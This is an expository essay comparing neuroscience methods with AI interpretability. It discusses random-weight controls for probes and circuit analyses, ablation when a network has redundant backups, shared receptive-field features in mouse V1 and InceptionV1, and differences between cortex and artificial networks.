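*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, proposes that the parts of a neural network tend to reflect what its task involves because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the whole network's performance. Engineers design a computer in layers, so that work on one doesn't require knowing the details of the others. The people who laid out the transistors didn't need to know about *Donkey Kong*, and the same chip can run a spreadsheet, so there is no reason for any transistor to correspond to something in the game. Brains, like networks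 in training, change gradually, through development and learning, and can't replace one level while leaving the others alone.

The essay offers this as a guess, but it explains a difference in results. Researchers studying InceptionV1 found curve detectors whose weights, responses and use by later layers all fitted one description, and nobody found anything comparable by applying tuning curves to the processor. Even so, a tuning curve isn't sufficient evidence of a unit's role. Lindsay reviews several studies in which strong selectivity in single units mattered much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists would have assumed, and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

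Lindsay also prefers trained networks to processors for testing neuroscience's tools, partly because nobody knows in advance how the networks work. Jonas and Kording could recognise an adder because they had studied adders, and researchers with such knowledge may credit a method with an insight they already had. Lindsay suggests that researchers use a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then test it with a new experiment on the same network.

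### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software identified spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The software made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in AI. Researchers have used saliency maps, SAEs, circuit searches, and probes to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activity.

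The basic remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is the probability of so good a result if training had made no difference. With 100 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four match it, p is 5/101, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

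The paper applies this test to BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is present in the word itself and remains after passing through random layers, so all the layers would have passed a comparison with guessing. For this one property, then, the test detected something that training had added, and only in the middle layers. A probe can't show whether later layers use it.

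A third test measured how well a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Before the first layer, the probe already explained about 45 per cent of the variance. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better in the last few. Most of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the model's initial representation of the words.

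Comparing trained networks with untrained ones could change our view of how interpretability varies with depth. Untrained units scored above chance on Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic measure. If early layers get high ratings partly for features that an untrained network also has, some of the gap between them and the middle layers is weak evidence of what the network learned. Rating untrained copies of the vision transformers alongside the trained ones, without telling raters which is which, would show how much of the gap this explains. The audits of single units in language models need the same control. Pospisil and colleagues did include it in their curvature experiment.

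Random weights are only one of the controls that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Whether the finding depends on training at all |
| Randomise one block of layers | Whether it depends on what that block learned |
| Rotate a layer's activity at random | Whether it depends on the individual units, since the information stays the same but each new number mixes many units |
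| Shuffle the labels | Whether the method finds a pattern where there is none |
| Use a partly trained network | When in training the finding appears |

The rotation is the control most relevant to the claim that single units are the right thing to interpret. If people found the mixtures as easy to describe as the units, the units would have no special status. The paper also asks researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and which rival explanations remain. Most of these controls are easy to run, and they are an advantage of artificial networks that Olah's list leaves out, since nobody can make an untrained copy of a monkey's V4.

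### Ablation when there is a backup

Some wrong explanations would pass all these controls, because the trained network contains more than one route to the same answer. In the paper's minimal example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output would find only A or only B, and either would seem perfect. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 can reveal that both are involved, because the real output is then 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0.

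Brains and trained networks can both compensate for the loss of a part. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recovered. When researchers ablate attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

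A study in mice shows how to resolve such a case. Cells in both halves of a motor area stay active while a mouse waits to make a movement. When experimenters silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly afterwards, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each half could therefore maintain the plan by itself and restore it in the other.

Even when ablation is exact, the main difficulty is the number of combinations to try. The processor allows 3,510 single lesions but more than 6 million pairs. *Trading places* cites a proof that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of units. A circuit of 20 units has about a million subsets that could be ablated.

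Real networks may be easier to interpret than the worst case. Without the small circuit that Arora and colleagues identified, the rest of the model could hardly choose the right verb form, so it had no strong independent backup outside the circuit. This result covers only one narrow choice, however.

### Features found in both

The history of V4 is relevant to intermediate layers only if cortex and artificial networks have something in common, and they do share some features. The clearest recent example is from the primary visual cortex of mice, not from V4 or from monkeys. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report cells that they say closely parallel the InceptionV1 units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other.

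Researchers built digital twins of V1 cells from the cells' responses to 5,100 photographs. For each cell, they made 20 images that differed as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the cell's best response. In many cells, the images revealed a receptive field with two parts. One part required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. In 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture part preferred finer detail than the other part.

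The researchers confirmed the two-part structure by showing images to the mice. Images built from a fixed pattern and a texture drove the cells to 86 per cent of their response to the original varied images, compared with 31 per cent for images with texture throughout. The researchers suggest that such cells help find the edges of objects. In a test on the digital twins, they filled bird outlines and their backgrounds with different gratings, and 99 per cent of the cells responded most strongly to an image that included a boundary. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead responded most strongly to a single grating.

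These twins learned their features from the recordings, whereas the V4 twins were built on networks that classify photographs, so the resemblance is less likely to have come from an artificial network used to build them. But V1 is where neuroscience had its early success, and the matching units are in a fairly early part of InceptionV1. The evidence for the mid-level areas is the curvature tuning in AlexNet and the resemblance between optimised images for V4 cells and for network units, both of which have the weaknesses already described.

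Ding and colleagues also used a reconstruction of mouse V1 that records both responses and connections to compare 706 connected pairs of cells with pairs that lay close enough to connect but did not. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the receiving cell was more tolerant than the sending cell by an average of 0.16 in the connected pairs and 0.14 in the unconnected pairs. The difference is small and comes from only 19 sending cells, but it fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal about how complex cells gain their tolerance. The design of convolutional networks is based on the same idea.

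Shared features support the premise that intermediate layers compute things like those in V4, but they don't by themselves support the prediction of a stall, because descriptions carry over between artificial networks and cortex as well as difficulties. Once someone had described the network units for fine and smooth areas, others could look for the same thing in an animal.

### Where the two systems differ

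| | Visual cortex | Artificial networks | Easier to interpret in this respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of signals | Extensive feedback between areas | Forwards through the layers | Networks |
| Task and attention | Can change the response to an identical image | No effect in a plain convolutional network; part of the text in a language model | Networks |
| Repeatability | Responses vary from one showing to the next | The same input can give the same activity every time | Networks |
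| Layout | Neighbouring V4 cells often respond to similar things | The order of units in a layer is usually arbitrary | Cortex |
| Subject matter | Things the animal can see | For a language model, anything people write about | Cortex |
| Output | Signals to many other areas | Labels or words | Networks |

Neuroscientists most readily raise feedback as a difference between cortex and artificial networks. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter on brains and AI, lists it among the standard objections to comparing the two, since feedback connections dominate the cortex while the simplest artificial networks have none. *Ourselves* answers a related objection, that cells are much more complicated than units, by citing a theorem that a larger network of simple units can approximate any network of complex ones. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will produce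 it or that its units will be as easy to describe as the cells they replace.

The lack of feedback mostly makes interpretability easier, because a researcher can follow a signal from layer to layer without it looping back. Language models do have a loop when they generate text, since each token becomes part of the input for the next, and an early token can affect everything that follows. Anyone can read the text that is fed back, but the model also reuses internal results from earlier tokens.

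Attention in a monkey and attention in a transformer are different processes, but both make activity depend on more than the local input. In the experiment with coloured bars that Parker reviewed, the bar did not show which rule applied. A language model gets its rule from the prompt, so a researcher can change one word and run the model again.

Training on text makes a language model harder to interpret in some ways and easier in others. The model learns about subjects that have no counterpart in V4, such as grammar, law and computer code, and a description of one of its units may have to cover any of them. But people wrote the text, mostly about things they had words for, and the model's output, unlike V4's, is made of words.
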